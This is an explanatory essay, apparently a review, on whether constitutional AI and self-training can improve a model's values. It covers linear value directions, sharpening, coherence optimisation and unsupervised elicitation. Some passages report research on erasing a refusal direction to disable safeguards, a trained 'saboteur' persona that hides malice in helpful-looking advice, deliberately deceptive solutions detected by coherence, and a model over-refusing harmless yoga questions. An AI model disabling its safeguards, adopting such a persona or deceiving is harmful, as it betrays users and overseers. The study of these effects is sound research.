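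How strongly the inequality limits constitutional AI therefore depends on what makes values better. If better values are those that certain people would endorse after reflection, they are facts about those people, and a closed loop cannot add to the information about them that the starting model already contains. If improvement instead means applying familiar principles consistently in difficult cases, much of it may come from working out what those principles imply.

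## The view that a constitution draws out values the model already holds

A model can give better answers without gaining information if it was not using all the information it had. Young argues that constitutional training improves values in this way, starting from the example of the assistant's advice about the neighbour's wifi. If the assistant could tell that the advice was harmful, it is unclear why it gave it, but if it could not tell, it is unclear how its own critique could help.

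Young's answer is the latent value hypothesis. Pre-training text is full of people condemning, excusing and arguing about conduct, and a model that learns to predict it develops internal representations that track those judgements. Most text has nothing to do with ethics, though, so the model makes little use of these representations in ordinary writing. A question about harm makes the model use them, and training on the resulting judgements makes it do so unprompted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* similarly describes the judge's verdicts as evidence, from pre-training data, about what a word such as "harmful" means and how people apply it. The data processing inequality still holds on this view, so self-training can draw only on what pre-training left in the model and stops helping when that runs out.

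### Values as directions

At each layer, a network turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Young writes h(x,y) for the list that represents prompt x together with answer y. A direction v is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the answer's score along that direction, written ⟨h,v⟩. For example, an answer with h = (2, −1) scores 2 along (1, 0) and 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8).

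The theory assumes that one direction, v*, captures true value, which Young treats as safety:

$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^* \rangle + \varepsilon$$

S is how safe the answer really is, and ε is random noise that stands for whatever the representations miss. A generation direction, w, describes what the model tends to write:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y), w \rangle + g(x)$$

Here g(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. A constitution direction, v_c, describes what the judge prefers when given a principle. The judge in effect scores each answer as ⟨h,v_c⟩, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that it prefers one to the other, by the same formula as for a preference model.

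Training rewards the policy for high scores along v_c and charges β for each unit of KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that arrangement multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(⟨h,v_c⟩/β), then rescales. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y),\, w + \lambda v_c \rangle + g'(x), \qquad \lambda = 1/\beta$$

So training adds a multiple of the constitution direction to the generation direction. (In the RLHF formula, λ was the penalty weight itself. Here it is the reciprocal, so a larger λ means that the policy moves further.)

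### When training on its own judgements helps

For small λ, multiplying a probability by exp(λ⟨h,v_c⟩) is almost the same as multiplying it by 1 + λ⟨h,v_c⟩. After rescaling, average safety changes by λ times the covariance between an answer's safety and its constitutional score, taken over the answers that the model already gives. The covariance is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be safer. The noise drops out because Young assumes that it is independent of h, which leaves

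$$\text{change in average safety} \approx \lambda\, \langle \Sigma_w v_c,\, v^* \rangle$$

The matrix Σ_w describes how the activations vary together across the starting policy's answers. Training on the model's own judgements therefore helps, at least at first, if and only if ⟨Σ_w v_c, v*⟩ > 0. If the activations vary equally and independently, this means the angle between v_c and v* is less than 90 degrees.

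Suppose the assistant answers the wifi request safely half the time and harmfully the other half, and the safe answer scores one point higher under the constitution. With λ = 0.1, training raises the safe share from 50% to about 52.5%. If the assistant had answered safely only 1% of the time, the same training would add about 0.1 percentage points, and if it had never answered safely, the share would stay at zero. This may be one reason the revision stage is useful, since it makes harmless answers common before the judge starts ranking them.

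The result of training also depends on the matrix. If a constitution mostly rewards politeness and slightly rewards safety, its direction points partly towards v*. But training on that constitution makes the model less safe if the model's politest answers are also its most harmful.

Young gives a two-dimensional example in which the first coordinate is safety and the second is everything else, so v* = (1, 0). The starting policy, w = (0.1, 0.995), is nearly indifferent to safety. With a good constitution, v_c = (0.95, 0.31), and λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). Rescaled to length one, this is (0.63, 0.78), so the safety component has risen from 0.1 to 0.63. A bad constitution, v_c = (−0.8, 0.6), gives (−0.7, 1.595), or (−0.40, 0.92) after rescaling, and the policy now favours harm.

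The policy's probabilities depend on the directions before rescaling. For two answers that differ by one unit of safety and are otherwise alike, they imply the following:

| Policy | Direction before rescaling | Chance of the safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.1, 0.995) | 52.5% |
| After training on the good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 74% |
| After training on the bad constitution | (−0.7, 1.595) | 33% |

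### How good the judge has to be

According to the paper's abstract, training improves alignment when v_c correlates with true values better than w does. The theorem requires only that v_c correlate positively with true values, so a judge with worse values than the policy can still improve alignment.

For example, a constitution direction of (0.05, 0.999) has an even smaller safety component than the policy's own 0.1. Adding it to w gives about (0.15, 1.994) and raises the chance of the safer answer from 52.5% to 53.7%. But the rescaled safety component falls from 0.1 to about 0.075, because all the policy's preferences have become stronger, mostly those unrelated to safety. Young defines alignment as average safety, so this is an improvement under the theorem, though it is a loss if alignment is measured by how large a part safety plays in the model's choices.

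The theory does not establish whether the correlation is positive in practice. Young argues that if only a small fraction η of pre-training text concerns values, then w should have a component of only about η along v*, while a constitution that asks about harm directly should have a component close to 1. If η were 1%, the gap would be about 0.99. This could plausibly explain why a model might judge better than it writes, but Young assumes the figure of nearly 1 for the constitution. Young also grants that the theory does not explain how a prompt's wording selects a direction, so its conclusions depend on the constitution selecting roughly the right one.

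The condition also applies only to a small step. The 2022 experiments used a penalty weight of 0.001, which corresponds to λ = 1,000. Real training presumably stops well short of the policy that value implies, but it still moves the policy a long way. The covariance among the policy's answers changes along the way, so an early gain could turn into a loss.

### The ceiling

How much there is to draw out depends on what Young calls encoding quality, ρ. Its square is the share of the variation in true safety that the representations capture. If ρ is 1 they capture all of it, and if ρ is 0 they capture none. Young's theorem says that even with the best possible constitution, the model falls short of what perfect knowledge of S would achieve by at least

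$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where σ_S is the standard deviation of safety across answers.

The proof concerns a choice between two answers whose safety is normally distributed. A chooser who sees each answer's true safety and picks the safer one gains an average of σ_S/√π over the mean, or about 0.564 standard deviations. A chooser who sees only ⟨h,v*⟩ gains ρ times as much. With ρ = 0.9, the gain is 0.508 standard deviations, a shortfall of 0.056, and the chooser picks the safer answer about 86% of the time. With ρ = 0.5, the gain and the shortfall are both 0.282, and the chooser picks the safer answer about 67% of the time.

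Young says that standard arguments extend the bound to whole policies but does not give them. With 16 answers to choose from instead of two, perfect knowledge gives an improvement of about 1.77 standard deviations, and the shortfall at ρ = 0.9 grows to about 0.18. The ratio ρ still applies, although the factor 1/√π is specific to the two-answer case. Encoding quality therefore limits the fraction of the possible improvement that a model can capture, but it does not by itself cap the model's safety, because choosing among more answers raises the total possible improvement.

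Imperfect wording lowers the fraction further. In the two-dimensional example, the good constitution had a correlation of 0.95 with v*. With an encoding quality of 0.9, the judge's scores would correlate with true safety at about 0.855. Young treats wording as a separate bottleneck, because a model could encode values perfectly and still not reach the ceiling if no available wording picked out the right direction.

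Larger models probably encode values better and so have a higher ceiling. If so, a developer who wants a better result should improve the judge's representations before collecting more of its judgments.

### Evidence that base models encode values

Young ran no experiments and relies on other people's studies of activations. The most important is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). For each of 13 chat models, the researchers averaged the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Erasing this direction in Llama-3 8B Instruct cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding the corresponding direction in Gemma 7B made it refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

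In an appendix to that study, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which have had pre-training but no training to follow instructions or refuse. The base models' activations lined up with these directions much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, as the chat models' did. Alignment training seems to have connected refusal to a distinction already present in the base models.

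The hypothesis requires this kind of gap between recognising harm and acting on it, but the evidence matches the hypothesis only loosely. The researchers did not test the effect of altering the direction in base models, so the finding there is only a correlation. They also compared different requests, whereas v* has to rank answers to the same request. A model might easily distinguish a question about stealing from one about gardening without being able to tell which of two answers about stealing does less harm.

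Refusal also involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a chat model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had stopped it from refusing. This supports the split between recognising harm and acting on it, but it also means the refusal direction is probably a poor stand-in for v*.

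Young's other main evidence is that safety training changes only a small number of directions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The model's average harmfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.05. With one of their two training methods, a single direction accounted for nearly all the change in each of the first ten layers. The change in later layers involved more directions, including some that responded to role-play and hypothetical framing. Young conjectures that values occupy only a few prominent directions because distinctions such as toxic and non-toxic come up so often in pre-training text.

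The inference is weak. Training with a simple goal, such as refusing, might produce a simple change however the model's values are structured. The starting model had already been through alignment training, and a much larger model wrote the reference answers. Pan and colleagues interpret the changes as directions that developed during safety training, and they note that features present before it, such as recognising toxic content, might not show up at all. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, disputes that safety has a linear subspace of its own.

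Some dispositions barely exist before alignment training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines the tendency to change an answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Four of five base models did this only 0.2% to 4% as often as their aligned versions. The corresponding direction in the models' internal representations was faintly present in the base models, but alignment tuning made it three to five times stronger and changed its orientation almost entirely. Although sycophancy is not a value that a constitution is meant to draw out, the result shows that a direction found in an aligned model need not have come from pre-training.

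### More direct tests

Two recent studies come closer to testing the mechanism. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports training models with probes as the only alignment signal. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, here harmfulness, from a model's activations. The models were instruction-tuned and either had never learned to refuse or had lost that ability through the erasure method of Arditi and colleagues. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, the models behaved better without becoming less useful.

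So a model's own representations can contain enough information about harm to train the model with. The models that never learned to refuse are stronger evidence of this, since the others might only have relearned what they were taught before. However, fitting a probe requires labelled examples, which may add outside information. Under the latent value hypothesis, a written principle can draw out what the model represents about harm without such examples.

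*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the improvement condition. If Young's linear model is right, training a model on one value should change its behaviour on another in proportion to how similar the two values' directions are. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's current constitution and four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of 49 values, then measured how much the training changed the model's choices in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommend different actions.

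To find a direction for each value, the researchers had the base model write answers supporting and opposing the value, then compared the activations. The similarity between two values' directions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects of training, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between the values' written descriptions. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric and the effects of training are not.

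This is good evidence that value directions exist before alignment training and are related to its effects. The correlation of 0.45 is a rough measure of the theory's accuracy, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The training data came from existing preference collections and filtered synthetic answers, so the study does not show that a base model's own judgements would have pointed in the right direction. It also cannot distinguish values the model learned from human writing from those it learned from chatbot output, which has spread through web text since 2022.

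### Constitutions that make a model worse

If a model learns decent norms from pre-training text, it presumably learns vicious ones too. According to Young's theorem on harmful constitutions, some constitutions activate antisocial directions and make the model worse than it was before training. The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that such wording exists, because the improvement condition already implies that a constitution makes the model worse if it points the judge away from v*.

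Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show something like this in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-looking advice, and trained three small open models on each. They first trained the small model towards the answers of a larger model playing the character. The small model then wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and training on 12,000 of these transcripts strengthened the traits. The saboteur's constitution reversed the changes that two benevolent ones had produced, making the models more argumentative and less remorseful.

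However, the character came from the larger model, and the smaller models had already been through instruction training. Maiya and colleagues therefore show that a written constitution can produce a bad character, but leave open whether the base model already had one.

A developer is more likely to do this by accident. Young suggests that instructions to be authentic, to avoid preaching or to respect a user's autonomy could each activate a direction that correlates negatively with safety, and nobody would notice from the text. The figure of 0.05 for written descriptions makes this worry more serious, because someone reading two principles would have almost no idea how training on one will affect the other. Liu and colleagues mention a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Young advises testing each constitution by the behaviour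 it produces and combining several, so that no single bad direction dominates.

### Where the linear model breaks down

The assumption that the noise ε is independent of h is much stronger than it looks. It implies that an answer scoring one unit higher along v* is one unit safer on average, however extreme the answer is, so optimising hard could not backfire. But suppose the judge gives undeserved credit to reassuring phrases. The error hardly matters among ordinary answers, because their use of these phrases varies little, but it grows if training keeps adding them. The stock reassurance of the over-trained models of 2022 looks like an example. In such cases the ceiling is too high, because it relies on a correlation measured among answers that the model gave before training.

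Some values also have a best middle amount. Say that three warnings in an answer are ideal, and that an answer loses the square of its distance from three. If a model gives one warning on average, with a variance of 1, its average score is −5. Moving the average to three raises the score to −1, and moving it on to five brings it back to −5. Even the early training pushes answers that already had too many warnings further off. Young accepts this as a genuine limitation and restricts the theory to values where more is always better, such as honesty. (A value that always increases but along a curve causes less trouble, since its average slope can take the place of v*.)

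Finally, people disagree about what v* is. Young's appendix replaces it with several directions, one for each value or group, and applies the improvement condition to each. For two values, the directions that improve both span 180 degrees minus the angle between the values. That is a third of all directions if the values are 60 degrees apart, a sixth if they are 120 degrees apart, and none if they are opposed. Young says that most constitutions improve both values when the angle is below 90 degrees, but that would require constitutions to cluster among the directions that improve both.

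One group might want frank advice about using drugs more safely, while another wants a refusal. Even if a model represented both positions accurately, its representations would not determine how much weight each should get. Young's claim that training improves alignment refers to alignment with values found in pre-training text, including the biases of that text. A constitution cannot draw out norms that the text lacks, such as local customs or attitudes that changed after the data were collected, and Young expects those to need human feedback.

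## The view that self-training concentrates and reconciles existing knowledge

Young looks for a model's unused knowledge in its activations. Two other theories make no assumptions about activations. Sharpening theory starts from the fact that a model writes one word at a time, so it can miss the answer it would rate highest. Coherence theory starts from the fact that a model answers each question separately, so its answers can contradict one another. In both theories, self-training improves a model only until it makes full use of what it learned in pre-training.

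### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training cannot create information and treat improvement as a computational problem. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Finding the most probable answer is much harder. In the worst case it is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

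Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. Three equally likely explanations can follow "Yes", while a single explanation follows "No" 90% of the time. Choosing word by word leads to "Yes" and one of its three explanations, a complete answer with a probability of only 20%. The most likely complete answer is "No" followed by its usual explanation, which has a probability of 36%.

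A self-reward is any score for an answer that comes from the model alone. It can be the model's verdict as a judge, or the share of sampled answers that reach the same conclusion. For their theorems, Huang and colleagues use the simplest choice, the log probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. Sharpening is training that moves probability onto the answers with the highest self-reward. If y*(x) is the top-scoring answer, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened when it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, it gives its top answer at least 60% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Getting past 50% matters most, because picking the most probable word at each step then always produces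 the top answer, provided no other answer ties for the top score.

This definition does not require the top answer to be good. The ceiling on accuracy is the share of prompts on which the top answer is correct, like the 80% in the earlier example of yes/no questions. Another round with the same kind of reward adds nothing, because sharpening does not change which answer is most likely. A constitutional judge also fits the framework, with its verdict as the self-reward, although Huang and colleagues did not test one.

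### The cost of a rare answer

The simplest way to sharpen a model is to sample N answers to each of n prompts, keep the answer with the highest self-reward for each prompt, and fine-tune on those. An answer that never turns up in the samples cannot be kept, so the cost depends on coverage:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the number of samples it takes on average to see the top answer once, averaged over prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model, with probability at least 1 − ρ, from a total of

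$$m = n \cdot N = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, \log(|\Pi|/\rho)\, \log(1/\delta)}{\delta\, \epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, and the proof assumes that one of them reproduces the filtered answers exactly. They also prove that, for the hardest families of models, no method that draws the same number of answers for every prompt can do much better. Drawing more answers for harder prompts improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

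The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the top answer at least once grows quickly as that answer becomes rarer:

| Probability of the top answer | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| Zero | no number is enough |

Long answers often have very small probabilities. If an answer depends on 50 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 1.1 quadrillion, and seeing it would take over 3 quadrillion samples. C_cov can also be misleading because it is an average. If the top answer has a probability of 50% on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C_cov is about 10,000, but a developer who can tolerate failure on 1% of prompts needs far fewer samples.

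If a helpful-only assistant almost never declines harmful requests, sampling more answers to the request alone would mostly yield more harmful ones. This is another reason to revise answers before ranking them.

### Reinforcement learning and exploration

Reinforcement learning can maximise the self-reward directly, with the usual penalty β for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward is the starting model's log probability, the best policy's probabilities are the original ones raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. If one answer starts at 40% and three others at 20% each, the first rises to 57% when β is 1 and to 91% when β is 0.25.

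Huang and colleagues first analyse a version that samples only two answers per prompt. It still needs coverage, as well as a margin γ, meaning that the top answer is at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other. The number of samples required grows with 1/γ², which is 1 if the top two answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, but 1,521 if they have 40% and 39%. Filtering avoids this problem because it picks the better of two near-equal answers whenever both are sampled.

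Exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse a method that tries unfamiliar answers and learns from their scores. Suppose an answer consists of 100 independent yes/no choices, and the model picks one option 60% of the time for each. The answer with all 100 of the more likely options has a probability of about one in 15 sextillion, so sampling will not find it. But a few hundred ordinary answers show which option is more likely for most of the choices, and a learner with the rule for combining the choices can then construct the full answer.

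Huang and colleagues prove a general version for models whose log probabilities are a weighted sum of d known features, the same linear form that Young assumes. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with d, whereas filtering can need exponentially many. Real language models don't come with a list of such features, and Huang and colleagues call the example stylised. But it does show that a model can still learn to give an answer that is almost absent from its samples, if the answer combines familiar parts in a predictable way.

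### Measured gains from sharpening

Before training anything, Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable answers are its best. They had seven models produce 50 answers to each question in six sets of mathematics, science and logic problems, then selected the most probable answer. This beat ordinary random sampling for every model on every set. On at least one set for each model, it also beat choosing the most probable word at each step. The gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples.

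They then fine-tuned two small models on the selected answers. Compared with word-by-word choice, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on a set of hard mathematics problems, 12.5% on logic questions and 1.8% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on the hard mathematics, with a standard error of more than half that gain. Each figure comes from the best point in a training run. If the researchers used the correct answers to choose that point, the figures somewhat overstate the gains.

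Choosing among more samples sometimes made accuracy worse. In some cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. In others, the most probable answers were short ones that left out the working, because each extra word lowers an answer's probability. A flat refusal from an assistant would also be favored for being short, which is a good reason to ask a judge about a principle instead of relying on probability.

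### Coherence across questions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, score a model's answers to many questions together. Take a list of questions q_1, q_2 and so on, and an answer sheet π that gives each one an answer a_n. The coherence of the sheet is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid q_n,\; q_1, a_1, \dots, q_{n-1}, a_{n-1})$$

Each term measures how well the model predicts an answer from the earlier questions and answers. The sum is the log probability of the whole sheet, so it is never positive. Its negative, −χ, is the number of bits needed to describe the sheet, which is lower for sheets that follow a pattern.

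In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. The probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, and four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, have a probability of 17.5% each. Mustard is the most likely sauce for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is one of the most likely for fries. Even so, mayonnaise on both is the most coherent combination, with a score of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

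Coherence optimisation is therefore sharpening applied to a whole sheet. Filtering would be hopeless here. If a model gives the right answer to each of 100 unrelated questions with a probability of 81%, it produces a fully correct sheet less than once in a billion attempts. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that changes one answer at a time:

1. Start with any answer to each question.
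2. Pick a question at random and remove its answer.
3. Show the model the other questions with their current answers, and sample a new answer after raising the probabilities to a power β and rescaling them.
4. Put the new answer on the sheet and return to step 2.

In the long run, the procedure visits each sheet in proportion to 2^{βχ}. Mayonnaise on both foods comes up 30% of the time when β is 1 and 79% of the time when β is 5. For a perfectly consistent reasoner, β = 1 would not improve accuracy, because each answer would appear as often as when the questions were answered separately. Any gain has to come from a higher β, or from the fact that real models don't connect their own answers until those answers appear together.

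The convergence proof assumes that the order of the questions does not matter, which is only roughly true of language models. It also requires that one sheet can be reached from another by changing one answer at a time. If mayonnaise on burgers never goes with ketchup on fries, a sheet with mustard and ketchup cannot become the mayonnaise sheet this way. If the combination is possible but very rare, the change may take impractically long, and a high β makes it take longer.

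### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues (their Theorem 5.5) concerns learning from N labelled questions with help from unlabelled ones. The learner chooses the sheet with the best accuracy on the labelled questions, minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the sheet. A prior, P, determines that number by giving each sheet a probability. Write L for log₂(1/δ), and A_Q for the average accuracy of sheets drawn from a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen sheet's accuracy α satisfies

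$$\alpha \ge A_Q - \sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{NL}}\;\big(H[Q] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\big)$$

where Q can be any distribution over sheets and o(1) vanishes as δ shrinks. (The published statement has a plus sign in front of the entropy H[Q], but the paper's own proof gives a minus. The conclusion is the same either way.) If Q is the source of the true answers, the guarantee is strongest when P is as close to that source as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model is the best approximation available.

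This is much weaker than a proof that self-training works. The theorem assumes labelled examples, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that optimising coherence without labels achieves the same thing. They also point out that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, and they did not compare their penalty with other kinds.

The theorem also requires L to be much larger than the average number of bits needed to describe a sheet drawn from Q. Suppose the true answers to 1,000 questions take 300 bits to describe and L is 3,000. Keeping the first subtracted term to 0.1 then takes 600,000 labelled examples, enough to look up every answer hundreds of times. The term that depends on the prior is only about 0.01.

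It is also doubtful that pre-training approximates the source of the true answers, since it approximates the source of the text. If a third of what people write about a subject repeats a myth, a better-trained model may reproduce the myth more faithfully.

### Experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. They then scored both kinds with a far weaker model of 0.6 billion parameters. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the measure was the probability of each solution by itself. When they instead measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. They suggest that a false argument must leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. It is unclear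 whether the same measure would catch deception that nobody had requested.

Another experiment applied a faster version of Gibbs sampling to a 1-billion-parameter model, which answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a later run with nearly the same set-up, it rose from 23.3% to 44.9% on the problems used in sampling and from 30.5% to 38.1% on 200 others. The gap between 35.6% and 44.9% suggests the exact size of the gain is unreliable, but the improvement on unseen problems is good evidence that the gain is real.

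The model's developer reports a score of 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts, so the procedure may mostly have recovered an ability that better prompts also bring out. Early attempts were unstable, and the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern. The researchers prevented much of this by using the initial examples, instead of the latest ones, in the prompts for half of the new answers.

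They also compared kinds of prior by using coherence to score the output of eight chat models and checking the scores against the models' public Elo ratings. As the priors grew larger, agreement with the ratings improved most for priors with only pre-training and least for those with ordinary chat training. This is weak evidence, since the ratings measure what people like and there were only eight models, but it favours using a pre-trained judge, as the basic version of constitutional AI does.

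### Labelling data without people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a close relative of coherence to label training data. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes claims such as "this solution is correct" and searches for true/false labels that predict one another:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

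The weight α balances the two terms. The rules about contradictions are simple, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be true, or that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on.

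Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with true labels |
| Is this answer to a question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% with true labels |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
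| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with true labels |

On the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the labels were not just copies of human guesses. The helpfulness and harmlessness row is the closest to constitutional AI. Its test answers came from a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result therefore suggests that ICM removed some of the noise in individual judgements, not that its values were better than people's.

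The team also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a preference model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. A preference model from Anthropic's production training gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with production-quality human labels. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with a constitution by labelling which response follows a principle more closely, but they would still have people check that the model interprets the principle as intended.

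ICM fails when the model would not naturally use the desired concept. In one test, a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM almost always gave every pair in the helpfulness task the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. It also did moderately worse than true labels when a smaller model judged whether answers were true.

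*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the ICM paper, tests how well such methods cope with less convenient data. In place of ICM, it uses a related method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate. In this method, a model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own previous labels. The paper also tests several methods that read activations.

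When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Other tests used training sets with few or no malicious examples, or mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method worked reliably on any of these problems, and combining methods helped only partly. A constitutional judge could similarly sort answers by politeness when the principle is about harm.

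### Two consistent answer sheets

Suppose Anna is older than Ben, who is older than Carl. A model that doesn't know their ages gets three questions: is Anna older than Ben, is Ben older than Carl, and is Anna older than Carl? "Yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no" are both consistent. If the model gives each set of answers a probability of 40%, both have a coherence of −1.32, although one is entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Maximising coherence selects one of them arbitrarily. Average accuracy is still 50%, as it was when the model answered each question separately, but now the model gets either all three answers right or all three wrong.

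A slight initial preference for the right or wrong sheet can greatly change the final accuracy. Suppose the model assigns 45% probability to the wrong sheet and 35% to the right one, with the other 20% spread evenly over the four logically possible mixed sheets. When it answers the questions separately, its accuracy is 45%. With β = 10, Gibbs sampling selects the wrong sheet about 92.5% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 7.5%. If the probabilities of the right and wrong sheets were swapped, accuracy would rise from 55% to about 92.5%.

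Qiu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that pre-training already makes most false but consistent sheets improbable. They require only that the true sheet be more coherent than the average sheet drawn from the model. The example meets that condition, with a coherence of −1.51 for the true sheet against an average of −1.91, yet the procedure still favours the wrong sheet. Labelled examples could correct this, but a closed loop has none. Asking more questions could also help if the model happens to have learned, say, that Anna started school before Ben was born.

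Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models are failures of consistency, such as changing an answer to suit the user. They support training for consistency, but would add an outside check based on known answers or rewards to rule out trivial solutions. For instance, a model that says "yes" to everything never changes its answer when someone rephrases the question.

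### Reflective equilibrium

When applied to values, such a process aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. John Rawls introduced this term in 1971 for the state that people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. For example, the principle that one should never help anybody get around a password agrees with the judgement that helping someone into a neighbour's wifi is wrong. But it also forbids helping a woman who has locked herself out of her own router, which seems absurd, so one limits the principle to other people's networks. The new principle may then cast doubt on another judgement, such as that using a friend's login is harmless.

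Qiu and colleagues regard coherence optimisation as a way to compute such an equilibrium. The 2022 version of constitutional AI does only half of this, because it revises the model's answers but not the principles. If a principle has an absurd consequence, training makes the model accept the consequence.

An equilibrium can also be strange. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. Although the scientific answers were in the majority, they gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming." The researchers say they chose a set-up where the effect was especially clear, but the answers still became more alike without becoming better.

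The standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that a consistent view can be a bad one. A man who thinks that only his own nation matters can judge every case accordingly without contradicting himself. Qiu and colleagues answer that mistaken ideologies usually fail because they are inconsistent, as the defence of slavery did when it contradicted the idea of universal human rights.

Inconsistent beliefs can be reconciled in more than one way. For example, the claims that all people have equal rights, that slavery denies some people those rights, and that slavery is just cannot all be true. Giving up any one of them restores consistency, so a defender of slavery can give up the first. People keep the beliefs they hold most firmly, and new experience can change which beliefs those are. A model in a closed loop gets no new experience, so which claim it gives up depends on how strongly the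 pre-training text supports each one.

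## The view that repeated rounds can compound

Sharpening and coherence stop producing gains because the model's standard of judgement stays the same. Once a model reliably gives the answers it rates highest, another round with the same ratings changes almost nothing. Optimists about self-training think the ratings can improve too. A language model judges an answer by following instructions, so training it to follow instructions better may also make it a better judge. The next round would then start from better labels, and the policy and the judge could keep improving each other.

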